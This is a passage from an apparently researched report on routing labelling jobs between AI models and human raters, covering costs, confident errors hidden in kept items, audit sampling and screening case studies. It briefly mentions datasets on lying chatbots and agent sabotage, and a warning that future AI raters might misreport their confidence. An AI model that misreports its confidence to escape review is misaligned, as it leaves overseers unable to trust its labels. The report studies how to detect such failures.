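| Zeng and colleagues | 2026 | benchmark questions | a label priced at 32,768 tokens, without calibration | 46–86% | 3–5% wrong, if people never err |
| Shi and colleagues, plain cut-off | 2026 | eight mixed datasets | items referred | 90% | 67.7% right, against 64.6% for people alone |
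| Hakimi and colleagues, no routing | 2026 | hostile comments | pay for labels, without the human labels on the test set | about 90% | better classifiers on three of four base models |

The savings depend more on the required accuracy than on the routing method. Candès and colleagues needed 95% of the final labels to be right, so their model could label few items on its own. Shi and colleagues' cut-off only had to match crowdworkers who were wrong on a third of the items, so they could leave nearly everything to the model.

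### When does the saving disappear?

If people charge *h* to settle an item, and the gold labels and audit together cost *F*, routing is cheaper than people alone when

coverage > *m*/*h* + *F*/(*N* × *h*)

This assumes that referred items take no longer than others. The second term makes it hard to save money on small datasets. If gold labels and audit cost $1,000, people cost $0.55 an item and the model is free, a job of 2,000 items saves money only if coverage is above 91%, while a job of 100,000 items breaks even at under 2%.

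Strict accuracy targets reduce the savings from routing by lowering coverage, the share of items left to the model. Under the 5% error limit, Candès and colleagues could leave only 14% of the political-bias articles to GPT-4o. A developer who pays $0.36 for each model answer would lose money at that coverage.

Routing items to people can also be less accurate than using the model alone. On Hartmann's pronoun task, the best model, Kimi K3 with web search, was right on 94.5% of items. The majority vote of the students and self-described language experts, with about a dozen answers per item, was right on 86.2%, and only one of the 73 annotators beat the model. Referring items to that group would cost money and probably lower accuracy, unless the group happened to be strong on the items the model was unsure about. Donhauser and colleagues found something similar on the harder version of their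 task, where annotators also had to mark the exact words. Systems trained on the model's labels beat those trained on the crowd's in all four comparisons. Systems trained on expert labels did best in three of the four, so a developer with a strict standard might skip the crowd and refer items straight to experts.

Cost per label leaves out part of what the people in Hartmann's study contributed. Many of them marked "everyone" and "no one" as generic, against the instructions, and their comments led him to notice that his categories were inconsistent and revise them. The models mostly followed the inconsistent instructions.

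Expensive mistakes can turn a saving into a loss even when coverage is high. The break-even rule for referring a single item also applies to the kept items as a group. Suppose an expert charges $6 per item and is wrong on 3% of items, and a nearly free model is wrong on 7.6% of the items it keeps, as in the fact-checking example. Each kept item saves about $6 but is 4.6 percentage points more likely to be wrong, so the saving disappears when a mistake costs about $130. If a mistake costs $500, the developer loses an average of $17 on each item the model keeps, even though 85% of items are handled without a person.

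## How do errors hide in the items the model keeps?

People can correct a model's mistakes only on the items they see. In the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, the model got about 236 of the 1,918 sentences wrong. About 111 of those errors were on the 280 sentences it referred, and the other 125 were on the 1,638 it kept. Better raters reduce only the 111:

| Who settles the 280 referred sentences | Errors on referred sentences | Errors on kept sentences | Whole system right |
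|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 111 | 125 | 87.7% |
| Unassisted people, majority vote | 80 | 125 | 89.3% |
| People with evidence, majority vote | 43 | 125 | 91.3% |
| People who never make a mistake | 0 | 125 | 93.5% |

(The error counts are estimates from the reported percentages, so they may be off by one or two.)

With evidence-assisted raters, about three quarters of the errors left in the finished labels were on sentences the model had kept. Even perfect raters would add only another 2.2 points.

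Sending the kept sentences to the same people would make the labels worse. Their majority vote was right on 80.6% of the whole set and 71.3% of the referred sentences, so it must have been right on about 82% of the kept ones. That is roughly 290 errors, compared with the model's 125. The model's errors are mixed in with about 1,500 correct labels, and correcting them would require someone more accurate than the model on the sentences it labels with high confidence.

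### Why ordinary monitoring misses them

In a routed system, humans label only the items the model refers to them, which are the ones it was least sure of. A developer can track how often the human labels agree with the model's, but the agreement rate gives no direct information about the items the model kept.

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this situation in *The Selective Labels Problem*, using bail as their example. A court finds out whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases her, so the defendants with known outcomes are not a random sample of all defendants.

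In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes a version of this problem that he encountered while advising a microlending company. Loan officers decided on applications, and the company had repayment records only for the loans they approved. If an AI system would have refused one of those loans, the company could check whether the borrower had repaid. If the system would have approved someone the officers had turned down, the company had no repayment record to check.

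Ben-Michael and colleagues show, as D'Amour explains, that without further assumptions an evaluator can use such records only to bound the AI system's performance. The bounds come from assuming that all the unobserved cases would have gone badly, and then that they all would have gone well.

The same reasoning applies to the 1,918 sentences. Suppose the labels on referred sentences are correct and show that the model was right on 169 of the 280. Its accuracy on the whole set could then be anywhere from 9%, if every kept label were wrong, to 94%, if every kept label were right. This 85-point gap equals the coverage, and collecting more ratings of referred sentences would not narrow it.

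Routing is simpler than lending in that a router acts on a recorded score, so the developer knows exactly why it kept each item. Loan officers may act on impressions that no file records. But a fixed cut-off removes any overlap between the checked and unchecked cases. In lending, two groups of officers with different policies approve different applicants, and D'Amour describes how to combine their records to tighten the limits. With a cut-off of 0.62, the router refers every sentence that scores 0.58 and none that scores 0.95. The developer would have to extrapolate from low scores to high ones, which works only if she has interpreted the score correctly.

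### Why is a model confident when it is wrong?

The simplest cause is a misconception that the model repeats. When the confidence score is the agreement between runs, extra runs only give a more precise estimate of how often the model gives a particular answer. If it gives the same wrong answer 98% of the time, the score will be close to 0.98.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how common such errors are. They asked nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, trivia and science questions. For each question, they took the model's most likely answer and drew 15 more at random. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. Larger models made markedly fewer errors whose answers varied between runs, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly.

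If labelling models follow this pattern, an upgrade mostly removes errors that the router would have referred anyway. Suppose a small model gets 20% of items wrong, 15% with errors that vary between runs and 5% with errors that repeat. A larger model cuts the varying errors to 5% of items but doesn't reduce the repeated ones. The error rate halves, but the share of errors that agreement between runs cannot flag doubles from a quarter to a half.

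Tan and colleagues then tested how well several confidence scores separate wrong answers from right ones, using equal numbers of each kind of error. These are average AUROCs over four models and two datasets, calculated from their individual results:

| Confidence score | Errors that vary between runs | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of meanings across runs | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.75 | 0.56 |
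| Model's own judgement of whether the answer is true | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.89 | 0.75 |

The spread across runs fails to detect self-consistent errors almost by definition, because the researchers used repeated runs to sort the errors. The other scores don't depend on repeated runs, but all of them did worse on self-consistent errors too. Token probabilities were only a little better than chance, while the probes kept much of their value. The researchers suspect that the errors come from common misconceptions in the training data or from biases introduced in later training, but they tested neither explanation.

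These were short factual answers from models released in 2024. A labelling model that searches the web might repeat itself less often, or it might find the same misleading page in every run.

### Items unlike the calibration sample

The two probes in the table also detected errors less well when new items differed from the ones used to build the score. Moving from trivia to science questions, or the reverse, lowered the AUROC by 0.06 on confident, self-consistent errors but by only 0.02 on varying ones.

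A shift like this can also make a routed system seem to perform better. Suppose the fact-checking system receives its usual 1,918 sentences and 1,000 more about a newly launched product. The model scores every new sentence at 0.95 and gets 400 of them wrong.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sentences referred to people | 14.6% | 9.6% |
| Model's accuracy on referred sentences | 60.5% | 60.5% |
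| Kept-item error rate | 7.6% | 19.9% |

The developer can see the first two rows, which show a system that needs less human work and performs as well as before. The gold labels she bought to set the cut-off don't help, because they came from the old mix of sentences.

### Groups for whom the score is worse

An average error rate can also hide a group of items on which high confidence is very little evidence that the model is right. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa et al., 2020) studied classifiers that answer only when their confidence is above a cut-off, using five datasets in which a model can learn a shortcut. In one, the task is to detect fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then does badly on patients who have the fluid but no tube, who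 are the most likely to be untreated.

The researchers grouped the items by label and shortcut feature, then raised the confidence cut-off step by step. Average accuracy on the kept items improved on every dataset, but the worst group's accuracy often didn't. When the task was to identify hair colour in celebrity photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell as the cut-off rose. On three datasets, including the X-rays, it rose at some cut-offs and fell at others. On a language task about whether one sentence follows from another, it rose from 65% to 75% when the model kept half the items, while the second-worst group's accuracy rose from 77% to 95%.

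Jones and colleagues explained this using the margin, which is the model's confidence, made negative if the answer is wrong. They scaled confidence so that 0 means a probability of 50% and 1 means about 88%. A cut-off at 1 removes every item with a margin between −1 and 1. This usually removes a larger share of a group's errors than of its right answers if the group's margins centre above zero, and the reverse if they centre below zero.

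In this invented example, margins are bell-shaped in both groups, with an average of 1.5 in the common group, −0.5 in the rare group, and a standard deviation of 1 in each.

| | Common group (90% of items) | Rare group (10% of items) | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with no cut-off | 93.3% | 30.9% | 87.1% |
| Share kept with the cut-off at 1 | 69.8% | 37.5% | 66.5% |
| Right among kept items | 99.1% | 17.8% | 94.5% |

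The cut-off raises overall accuracy by more than 7 points but makes the labels on the rare group much worse. That group accounts for 10% of the items and about 85% of the errors the model keeps. With bell-shaped margins, a cut-off raises a group's accuracy if it was above 50% before any cut-off and lowers it if it was below. Jones and colleagues proved a more general version for symmetric margins whose distribution also meets a condition on its shape.

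The researchers also compared each classifier with an imaginary one that kept the same numbers of right and wrong answers but drew them at random from all groups. The real classifiers did substantially worse on the worst group, so they weren't merely preserving an existing gap. When they trained models to be about equally accurate on every group, raising the confidence cut-off helped every group. This training requires knowing which group each example belongs to, which developers often don't know.

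These experiments used image classifiers and an early language model, trained on data chosen because it contains shortcuts. The size of the effect is unknown for current language models that label from instructions.

A later study found a more even pattern. In *Knowing When to Defer*, Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) predicted whether students would answer their next mathematics question correctly and set aside the 20% of predictions with the most uncertainty for a teacher. The share set aside was between 16% and 23% in each of four ability groups, and lowest for the weakest students, at 16% to 17%. But equal referral rates don't guarantee equal error rates on the predictions the model keeps, and the paper doesn't give those error rates by ability.

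In the same study, the error rate among the predictions set aside was only 1.45 to 1.60 times the rate among the rest. With a fifth of the predictions going to teachers, they would see 27% to 29% of the errors, and the others would remain in the predictions the model keeps. Jain and colleagues' score did better, since the 15% of sentences it sent to people contained 47% of the errors.

### Rare labels

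Errors on a label that seldom applies can hide in a similar way, though the evidence is less direct, because the groups that Jones and colleagues studied combined a label with another feature. Suppose a model keeps 1,000 transcripts of AI agents at work, 20 of which contain sabotage, and confidently labels them all harmless. Its error rate on the items it keeps is 2%, which is within a 5% limit, but it has missed every case that the labelling was meant to find.

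Errors on safety tasks can fall mostly on one label. Shi and colleagues studied household-robot tasks that spell out the objects and actions involved. People correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Claude Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused two that people accepted. On safe tasks, Sonnet was right on 15 that people got wrong, and people were right on one that Sonnet got wrong. The router kept tasks with the model when its five runs agreed, which blocked 39 of the people's corrections on unsafe tasks with Sonnet and 18 with Gemini.

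Confident errors can also come from a disagreement about the task, as may have happened when the decision model Jev labelled empathy. All these causes can produce errors without the model misreporting its confidence. If a model has reason to misreport, as Jain and colleagues warn that future AI raters might, a developer can't rely on the model's score.

### Why a second model is a weak check

A cheap way to look for errors among kept items would be to have another model label them as well. This works only if the two models fail on different items. Sonnet and Gemini often fail on the same ones, which is why their correlation was 0.60, against 0.41 for a model and a committee of people. Shi and colleagues' accuracy figures for the 3,163 test items show what that means in practice:

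| Checking Sonnet's labels with | Checker's own accuracy | Both wrong | Both wrong if errors were unrelated | Share of Sonnet's errors the checker gets right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 64.9% | 25.1% | 11.6% | 24% |
| Three people | 64.6% | 20.9% | 11.7% | 37% |

Gemini and the people are almost equally accurate, so the difference comes from which items they get wrong. On seven of the eight datasets, people were right on more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini was. In every dataset, people also correctly answered some questions that both models missed.

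Agreement between the models is therefore poor evidence that a label is right. If every question had only two possible answers, two wrong models would always agree. Sonnet and Gemini would then agree on 82% of the items, and 69% of those labels would be right, compared with the 67% of all items that Sonnet got right alone. If their errors had been unrelated, they would have agreed on 55% of the items and been right on 79% of those.

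Tan and colleagues reached a more hopeful result. Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer in every run. Adding a second model's internal state to their probe also improved its detection of such self-consistent errors.

The two findings are compatible. Trivia questions have many possible wrong answers, so two models can both be wrong and still disagree, which warns the developer. When the choice is between "accurate" and "inaccurate", two models that are both wrong must agree. The 9.6% also leaves out questions on which Llama was wrong in some other way. And Shi and colleagues chose datasets that are hard for models, which probably increases the number of items that both models get wrong. A second model should be a better check on open-ended answers than on the yes-or-no judgements that make up many labelling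 jobs.

### Different routers, the same missed corrections

A router that ignores confidence might still catch errors that agreement between runs fails to flag. Shi and colleagues compared agreement-based routing with their prompted router, which reads only the question. They counted the items on which a router kept the model's label even though the model was wrong and people were right.

On the three datasets about lying chatbots, sabotage by agents and unsafe robot tasks, both kinds of router missed the same 59% or so of these corrections. With Sonnet, that is about 70 of roughly 120 corrections. On the other five datasets, both missed the same 3% of corrections with Sonnet and 4% with Gemini.

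This is partly because the question-reading router's prompt made the AI system the default choice and instructed the router to leave transcripts of agents at work to the AI unless the suspicious behaviour was plainly social. On fact-lookup questions, by contrast, the router sent 98% of items to people. A router that sends nearly everything to people misses almost no corrections, so the low figures of 3% and 4% are little evidence of its skill.

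On unsafe robot tasks with Sonnet, the question-reading router found five corrections and the agreement-based router found eight different ones. Using both would have recovered 13, still far fewer than the 39 that unanimous runs blocked.

### What happens when the labels train a reward model

Wrong labels do more damage when they follow a pattern. From preference pairs, a reward model learns a score *s* for each answer such that

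chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*s*_A − *s*_B)))

If A is labelled as better in 95% of similar pairs, the gap between the scores settles at ln(0.95 / 0.05), or about 2.9. Suppose a developer has 10,000 labelled pairs, of which 500 are wrong. If the errors are spread evenly over all kinds of pairs, about 5% of the labels in each kind are wrong. The gaps shrink somewhat, but the correct choice still gets the higher score in every kind.

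Suppose the 500 errors are all on one kind of pair, in which the worse answer cites a source that doesn't support its claim. The labelling model prefers the answer with the citation and has high confidence in that label, so it keeps all 500 pairs and labels them all wrongly. The overall error rate is still 5%, but on this kind of pair the reward model learns to prefer the worse answer. More labels of the same kind would strengthen that preference.

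Training a chatbot against the reward model then turns an occasional fault into a common one. A simple form of this training generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose 10% of the chatbot's answers contain an unsupported citation and those answers always score highest. If the developer keeps the highest-scoring of 4 answers, 34% of the selected answers have the fault, and if the developer keeps the highest-scoring of 16, 81% do. Reinforcement learning also makes the fault more common, through many small updates.

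This sequence is inferred from how reward models work, and no experiment with routed labels has tested it. Jain and colleagues and Shi and colleagues both rely on earlier work when they warn that unreliable feedback can reward answers that look good but aren't. The concern also applies to human labels, since Shi and colleagues expect the mistakes of hurried raters to end up in the systems trained on their judgements.

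The closest measurements come from Hakimi and colleagues' comment classifiers. The classifiers were mostly better when trained on a model's labels, but they were also more often confident when wrong.

A second round of labelling would make the problem harder to see. The retrained chatbot would write more answers with unsupported citations, and the system would keep them because the same labelling model is confident about them. The referral rate would fall because the model would be confident about more of the chatbot's answers. The people labelling referred items would see the fault only in answers that the model was unsure about for some other reason.

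## How can hidden errors be found, and what does checking cost?

A developer can estimate the kept-item error rate by paying people to judge a random sample of the kept items, called an audit sample. The estimate is the share of the sample that the model labeled incorrectly.

### Drawing and reading an audit sample

The auditors should not see the model's label. In the fact-checking experiments, raters who saw the model's verdict and reasoning were right on only about 45% of the referred sentences that the model got wrong. If auditors caught errors at that rate, a true error rate of 7.6% would look like 3.4%. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, warn that reviewers are also swayed by knowing which pile a document came from, and even by the order in which they see documents. A careful developer therefore shuffles the kept items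 in with others and hides the scores.

If a share *p* of the *n* checked labels is wrong, the 95% margin of error is roughly

margin = 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

If the true rate is 7.6%, 200 checks give a margin of 3.7 percentage points either way, so the developer learns that the rate is probably between 4% and 11%. Halving the margin takes four times as many checks.

The size of the whole set hardly enters into it. In the example with 1,918 sentences, 200 checks would add 71% to the 280 items that people already judge. In a set of a million sentences with the same share of referrals, people judge about 146,000, and the same 200 checks add 0.14%. (When the sample is a large part of the kept items, the margin shrinks a little, here to 3.4 points.)

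Labels on the referred sentences alone show only that the model's accuracy on the whole set is between 9% and 94%. Auditing 200 sentences narrows this to a range about 6 points wide, but it would find and correct only about 15 of the roughly 125 wrong labels among the kept sentences.

If the auditors find no errors at all, the margin formula gives zero, which is clearly too optimistic. The developer should ask instead which error rate would produce a clean sample only 5% of the time:

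(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

For a limit of 1%, this gives the roughly 300 clean checks mentioned earlier. If one error turns up, the same limit requires 473 checks, and if two turn up, it requires 628. The model's true error rate also has to be well below the limit for it to pass reliably. At a true error rate of 0.5%, 300 checks turn up no errors only 22% of the time, and at 0.1%, 74% of the time.

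### Checking doubtful items more often

An audit doesn't have to treat all kept items alike. Errors are usually more common just above the cut-off, so it pays to check more items there, as long as the developer corrects for it afterwards. Here is an invented set of 10,000 kept items with an overall error rate of 7.6%, and 200 checks to spend on it:

| | Just above the cut-off | High confidence |
|---|---|---|
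| Kept items | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Wrong labels (unknown to the developer) | 500 | 260 |
| Items checked | 76 | 124 |
| Chance that an item is checked | 3.8% | 1.55% |
| Errors found, on average | 19 | 4 |
| Each error found stands for | 26.3 items | 64.5 items |

The auditors find 23 errors in 200 checks, but the raw rate of 11.5% is far too high. Weighting each error by one over its chance of being checked gives 19 × 26.3 + 4 × 64.5, or about 760 errors in 10,000 items, which is correct. The margin of error is 3.2 points, compared with 3.7 for a plain random sample of 200 items. A plain random sample would need about 270 checks to match it.

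The weighted estimate is unbiased because, if the developer checks an item with probability π and counts any error she finds as 1/π errors, each error contributes π × 1/π = 1 on average. This works only if every kept item has some chance of being checked and she knows that chance. If she never checks the most confident items, the estimate misses their errors. If she checks one in a thousand of them, each error she finds adds 1,000 to the estimated error total, so the estimate can vary widely from sample to sample. PAC labels, which Candès and colleagues use to set cut-offs, also allow for this kind of weighted sample.

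### Letting the model's ratings do part of the work

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) uses the model's ratings as data to estimate an average human rating, such as the share of a chatbot's answers that clinicians would call adequate. The model rates every item, and people rate a random subset. The method predicts the human rating of each item from the model's rating and averages these predictions over all items. It then adds a correction based on the gap between the human and predicted ratings for each item that people rated, weighted by 1/π, where π is the probability that people rate that item. Poor predictions make the correction larger, but the estimate is still right on average because the developer set the probabilities.

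What the model's ratings save depends on R², the share of the variation in human ratings that they predict. Suppose a study would need *n** human ratings without a model. Rearranging Kim's variance formula, with *N* model ratings the study needs

human ratings = *N* × (1 − R²) / (*N*/*n** − R²)

With an R² of 0.70 and 2,000 model ratings, 65 human ratings are as informative as 200 without the model. More model ratings help very little, because the study would still need at least 200 × 0.30 = 60 human ratings. A weak model saves very few human ratings. At an R² of 0.1, a study that would need 100 human ratings without the model still needs 95 when the model rates 200 items and 92 when it rates 400.

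Dividing human ratings unevenly among items saves relatively few ratings. Kim works through a case in which the model predicts people's ratings well on half of the items (R² of 0.8) and poorly on the other half (0.3). The best split needs 94 human ratings, and by the same formula an even split needs about 101. In her most favourable case, the saving over an even split was 12.9%. A split that puts most of the ratings where the model is already reliable, however, needs 195.

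The two-thirds saving (65 for 200) does not carry over to an audit of kept items. That audit looks for wrong model labels, and the model's own score predicts those poorly once the doubtful items are gone. In the invented set above, knowing which column an item belongs to explains only about 11% of the variation in errors, so it saves about a tenth of the checks.

R² also has to be estimated from a pilot study. If the pilot suggests 0.70 and the true value is 0.50, the 65 ratings are equivalent to about 126, and the developer's answer is less precise than she planned.

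### How many expert judgements does safe automation need?

An audit measures one cut-off that is already in use. In *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, Cho and Sun (2026) ask how many judgements a developer must buy before she can hand over any work. In their setting, one model writes an answer, a second model (the verifier) scores it from 0 to 1 and gives feedback, and the first model revises it. The release rule has two settings, a pass mark and a limit on the number of rounds. The system releases the first answer that reaches the pass mark within the limit, or sends the task to an expert if none does.

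To choose the settings, the developer runs the system on pilot tasks, giving each task one of the pass marks at random, and an expert judges the first answer that passes. The experiments used three pass marks and up to ten rounds, giving 30 candidate rules. For each rule, the method calculates how likely it would be to see as few errors as observed if the rule's true error rate equaled the tolerance. The tests are strict enough that the chance of approving even one unsafe rule is at most 10%. The method then picks the approved rule that releases the most answers. If it approves none, experts do all the tasks.

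Testing 30 rules at once takes more checked answers than testing one. The shortcut behind PAC labels doesn't work here because it assumes that looser rules have higher error rates, and with repeated revision a looser rule can have a lower one. On one set of hard questions, allowing ten rounds at the strictest pass mark gave 1.5% errors among released answers, against 6.3% for a single round, though the single-round figure comes from only 2 errors in 32 answers.

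Cho and Sun tried the method on 8,495 questions about financial reports, allowing at most 5% of released answers to be wrong. After ten rounds, 88.7% of the answers were right, so releasing all of them would have exceeded the limit. With 1,000 expert judgements, the method approved a rule in only 3 of 30 repetitions and released 2.5% of new questions on average. With 3,000 judgements it released 17.5%, and with 5,000 it released 24.2%. About 1.2% of released answers were wrong at every budget, but this consistency is not very informative, because the method nearly always chose the same rule and tested it on the same questions. That rule released 250 of 1,000 answers, and 3 of those 250 were wrong.

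Simpler rules did badly. Releasing an answer after three or five high scores in a row, with a pass mark of 0.90 or 0.95, let through 77% to 87% of the questions, with 5.7% to 8.2% wrong. Requiring several perfect scores in a row was safe but let through at most 1.3% of the questions.

Much of the expert effort went into rules that were never going to pass. Looser pass marks release far more answers, so at most about 130 of every 1,000 judgements concerned the rule that won. If the developer had tested only that rule, 105 judged answers with no more than two errors would have been enough to show with 90% confidence that it was within the tolerance, and a rule with a 1.2% error rate would pass that test nearly nine times in ten. But she would have had to pick the right rule in advance. If judging an answer takes an expert as long as doing the task, she recovers the time spent on the 5,000 judgements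 after about 20,000 tasks, because a quarter of tasks are released.

A less demanding way to search for a routing rule is to choose it on one set of cases and test only that rule on another. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) do this in *READY or Not* for AI agents that audit patient records. Although two agents had almost the same accuracy on their own, 72.8% and 72.5%, the first needed people to review 39.2% of cases to reach 76%, while the second needed them to review only 29.6%.

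Some of the expert effort is unavoidable. Cho and Sun prove that the number of judgements any method needs must grow in proportion to

(ln(1/δ) + ln(1/η)) / Δ²

Here δ is the accepted chance of approving a rule that breaks the tolerance, η is the accepted chance of falling short of the automation target, and Δ is the gap between the rule's true error rate and the tolerance. The proof compares two systems that give the same answers and the same perfect scores, but one has an error rate safely below the tolerance and the other has an error rate just above it. Running the models more often can't distinguish the systems because their outputs are identical. Only expert judgements can, and each one provides a little information.

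An intermediate step in the proof gives actual numbers. For a tolerance of 5%, and 10% for both δ and η, the minimum is:

| True error rate among released answers | Fewest expert judgements for any method |
|---|---|
| 3.0% | 360 |
| 4.0% | 1,560 |
| 4.5% | 6,460 |

Their own method needs more judgements than the minimum. In a simulation with a 10% tolerance, it took 600 judgements to reach its target reliably when the error rate was 5%, and 16,300 when the error rate was 9%. A better model therefore saves money both by handling more items and by needing fewer judgements for approval.

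The lower bound is consistent with Kim's result that model ratings can replace human ones. It covers methods that must work in every case, including when the verifier's scores carry no information about errors. In that case, Kim's R² is zero and her method saves nothing either.

The financial experiment had no live experts. The "expert" judgements came from the benchmark's answers and a repaired automatic grader, with AI-assisted checks against the original reports. A researcher settled ambiguous cases. The guarantee assumes that experts judge correctly and that both models stay unchanged.

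### The elusion test in legal document review

Lawyers have been checking discarded items for years. A party to a lawsuit may have to hand over every document relevant to a request, and the collection can run to millions. A model picks out the documents that are probably relevant, and people review only those. The unread documents are called the null set, and the elusion rate is the share of them that are relevant. Relativity's *Review validation statistics*, a help page for review software, describes it as the "error rate of the discard pile". A reviewer estimates it by reading a random sample of the null set.

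In *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al*, a US case, the plaintiffs asked for a random sample of the null set (the discarded documents). The defendants offered only to talk if the plaintiffs reasonably believed that certain documents were missing. But someone who has never seen the discarded documents has little basis for such a belief.

A low elusion rate can mislead. Grossman and Cormack give the example of a collection in which 1% of documents are relevant and a useless search discards all of them. The elusion rate is only 1%, even though the search found nothing. Reviewers therefore need to convert the rate into a number of missed documents and compare it with the number of relevant documents found. If a search discards 900,000 documents and a sample of 1,600 of them contains no relevant ones, the true rate could be as high as 0.23% (the upper limit of a two-sided 95%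 confidence interval), or about 2,070 documents. (The 3/*n* rule gives 0.19% because it puts the whole 5% risk on one side.) Missing 2,070 documents would be minor if the search found 70,000 relevant ones, but if it found 3,000, it may have missed about two in five.

The same comparison helps with rare labels. In the earlier example, the model missed 20 cases of sabotage among the transcripts it kept. If people found another 10 cases among the referred transcripts, the whole system caught only 10 of 30.

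The protocol that Grossman and Cormack recommend samples every pile: 400 documents that the review marked relevant, 400 that human reviewers rejected, and 1,600 that the model discarded and no one read. A lawyer who knows the case judges all 2,400 in random order without knowing which pile they came from. Scaling each result to the size of its pile gives an estimate of recall, the share of all relevant documents that the review found. Grossman and Cormack adapted the protocol from a court order in a price-fixing case about chicken, which used samples of 500, 500 and 2,000, according to ACEDS's *TAR Protocol Rules the Roost*. A labelling developer could copy the design by sampling the items settled by the model, by non-experts and by experts, and having one group judge them all.

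### Searching for confident errors on purpose

Random checks are a slow way to find rare errors. Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011), in *Beat the Machine*, studied a classifier that kept advertisements off web pages containing hate speech. Fewer than one page in a thousand contains it. If the classifier is right on 95% of pages of each kind, a random search has to go through about 20,000 pages to find one hateful page that the classifier had cleared, and also turns up about 1,000 harmless pages that it had wrongly blocked.

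The researchers paid workers on a crowdsourcing site to submit pages that they thought would fool the classifier, and trusted judges checked the submissions. The payment rose with the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer, up to 50 cents. At first, workers had to wait for the judges and couldn't tell whether they were playing well, so the researchers added instant feedback on what the classifier had decided. Workers then submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, which were easy to find, so the researchers made a separate task for hateful pages that it had passed.

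In the final version, 27% of the pages that workers submitted exposed an error in the hate speech classifier. The firm's usual method, which checked equal numbers of pages at each level of confidence, found errors in 9%. For an adult content classifier, the rates were more than 25% for workers and 16% for the usual method. The two methods differed more in the severity of the errors they found than in the number. A quarter of the errors that workers found were pages that the classifier had called harmless with 100% confidence, while the usual method mostly found pages that it had only narrowly misclassified.

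The errors also had patterns. A model trained on some of the errors the workers found could correctly classify others, which would be unlikely if the errors were isolated. This makes such a search useful to a developer, who can send every item that fits a pattern to people. But 27% isn't an error rate, because the workers chose the pages, so she still needs a random sample to learn how often errors occur.

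*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) divides the items into groups and uses a bandit algorithm to search them for confident errors. The algorithm selects a few items from each group for checking, then selects more from the groups where checks find such errors most often. The method doesn't need access to the model's internals, and the developer can stop using the model for any group with many confident errors.

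If she already suspects a problem, she can look for it directly. Grossman and Cormack advise running keyword searches over the discarded documents for kinds of relevant document the review might have missed. In the earlier example of preference pairs, all the wrong labels involved unsupported citations. A random audit of 200 pairs would find about ten errors, and someone who read them side by side would probably notice the citations. Checking 50 more pairs with citations would then show whether the errors were concentrated there.

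### What an audit can miss

An average error rate does not measure how bad each error is. Suppose one kept item in a thousand is a dangerous plan that the model has labelled safe. These items add 0.1 percentage points to the error rate, and 300 random checks would miss all of them 74% of the time. It takes about 3,000 checks to have a 95% chance of seeing one. When some mistakes are much worse than others, Chatrath and colleagues allow a second limit on the worst outcomes alongside the limit on the average, but a sample that contains no severe errors gives little idea of how bad they would be. Targeted searches work better here if somebody can guess what to search for.

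An audit result also goes out of date. In the earlier example, 1,000 sentences about a new product raised the kept-item error rate from 7.6% to 19.9%, but an audit from before they arrived would still show 7.6%. A fresh audit of 100 kept sentences would usually reveal the increase, because 14 or more errors would turn up about one time in fifty at the old rate and more than nine times in ten at the new one. Small monthly audits are therefore safer than one large audit at the start, and a new model or prompt calls for another audit straight away.

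Auditors make mistakes too. According to Grossman and Cormack, two equally qualified reviewers will label the same documents differently about 30% of the time. With two possible labels, an auditor who is right with probability *a*, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the model's, will report

apparent error rate = *e* × *a* + (1 − *e*) × (1 − *a*)

where *e* is the true rate. If *e* is 7.6% and the auditor is right 95% of the time, the apparent rate is 11.8%, and nearly four in ten of the reported errors are the auditor's own. Ordinary crowd raters, who were right on about 82% of the kept sentences, would report about 23%. The 1% limit is out of reach for either group, because an auditor who is wrong 5% of the time will report about 15 errors in 300 perfect labels.

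Having a second auditor review the disagreements removes many of these false reports. But nobody rechecks the items on which the first auditor and the model made the same mistake, so the corrected rate can be too low. Grossman and Cormack suggest a check that they say no one had yet used. Two equally qualified teams judge the same sample, and the developer uses one team's labels as the gold labels to score both the system and the other team. If the system scores as well as the second team, its labels are about as good as that team's would have been. A developer whose model already outperforms her raters would need experts on both teams to make this a demanding test.

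## What have large services that route work this way found?

Published results on routing work by a model's score come from two breast-screening trials, a video platform and an online retailer. The share of items the model settles alone ranges from none in the first trial to all at the retailer. A service can sometimes learn about missed errors without paying for an audit. For example, a breast cancer that screening missed may show up as a lump a year later, and someone whose video a platform removed can appeal.

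### Breast screening in Sweden: one reader or two

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether an AI system could pick out the mammograms that need only one radiologist. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to standard double reading or AI-supported reading.

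The AI system, a commercial product called Transpara, gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and on scans that scored 8 or more they could also switch on marks around suspicious spots after a first look. They alone decided which women to call back for further tests, so the model kept no items in the sense used so far. If a scan's score was too low, it could miss a second reading, but one radiologist still read it.

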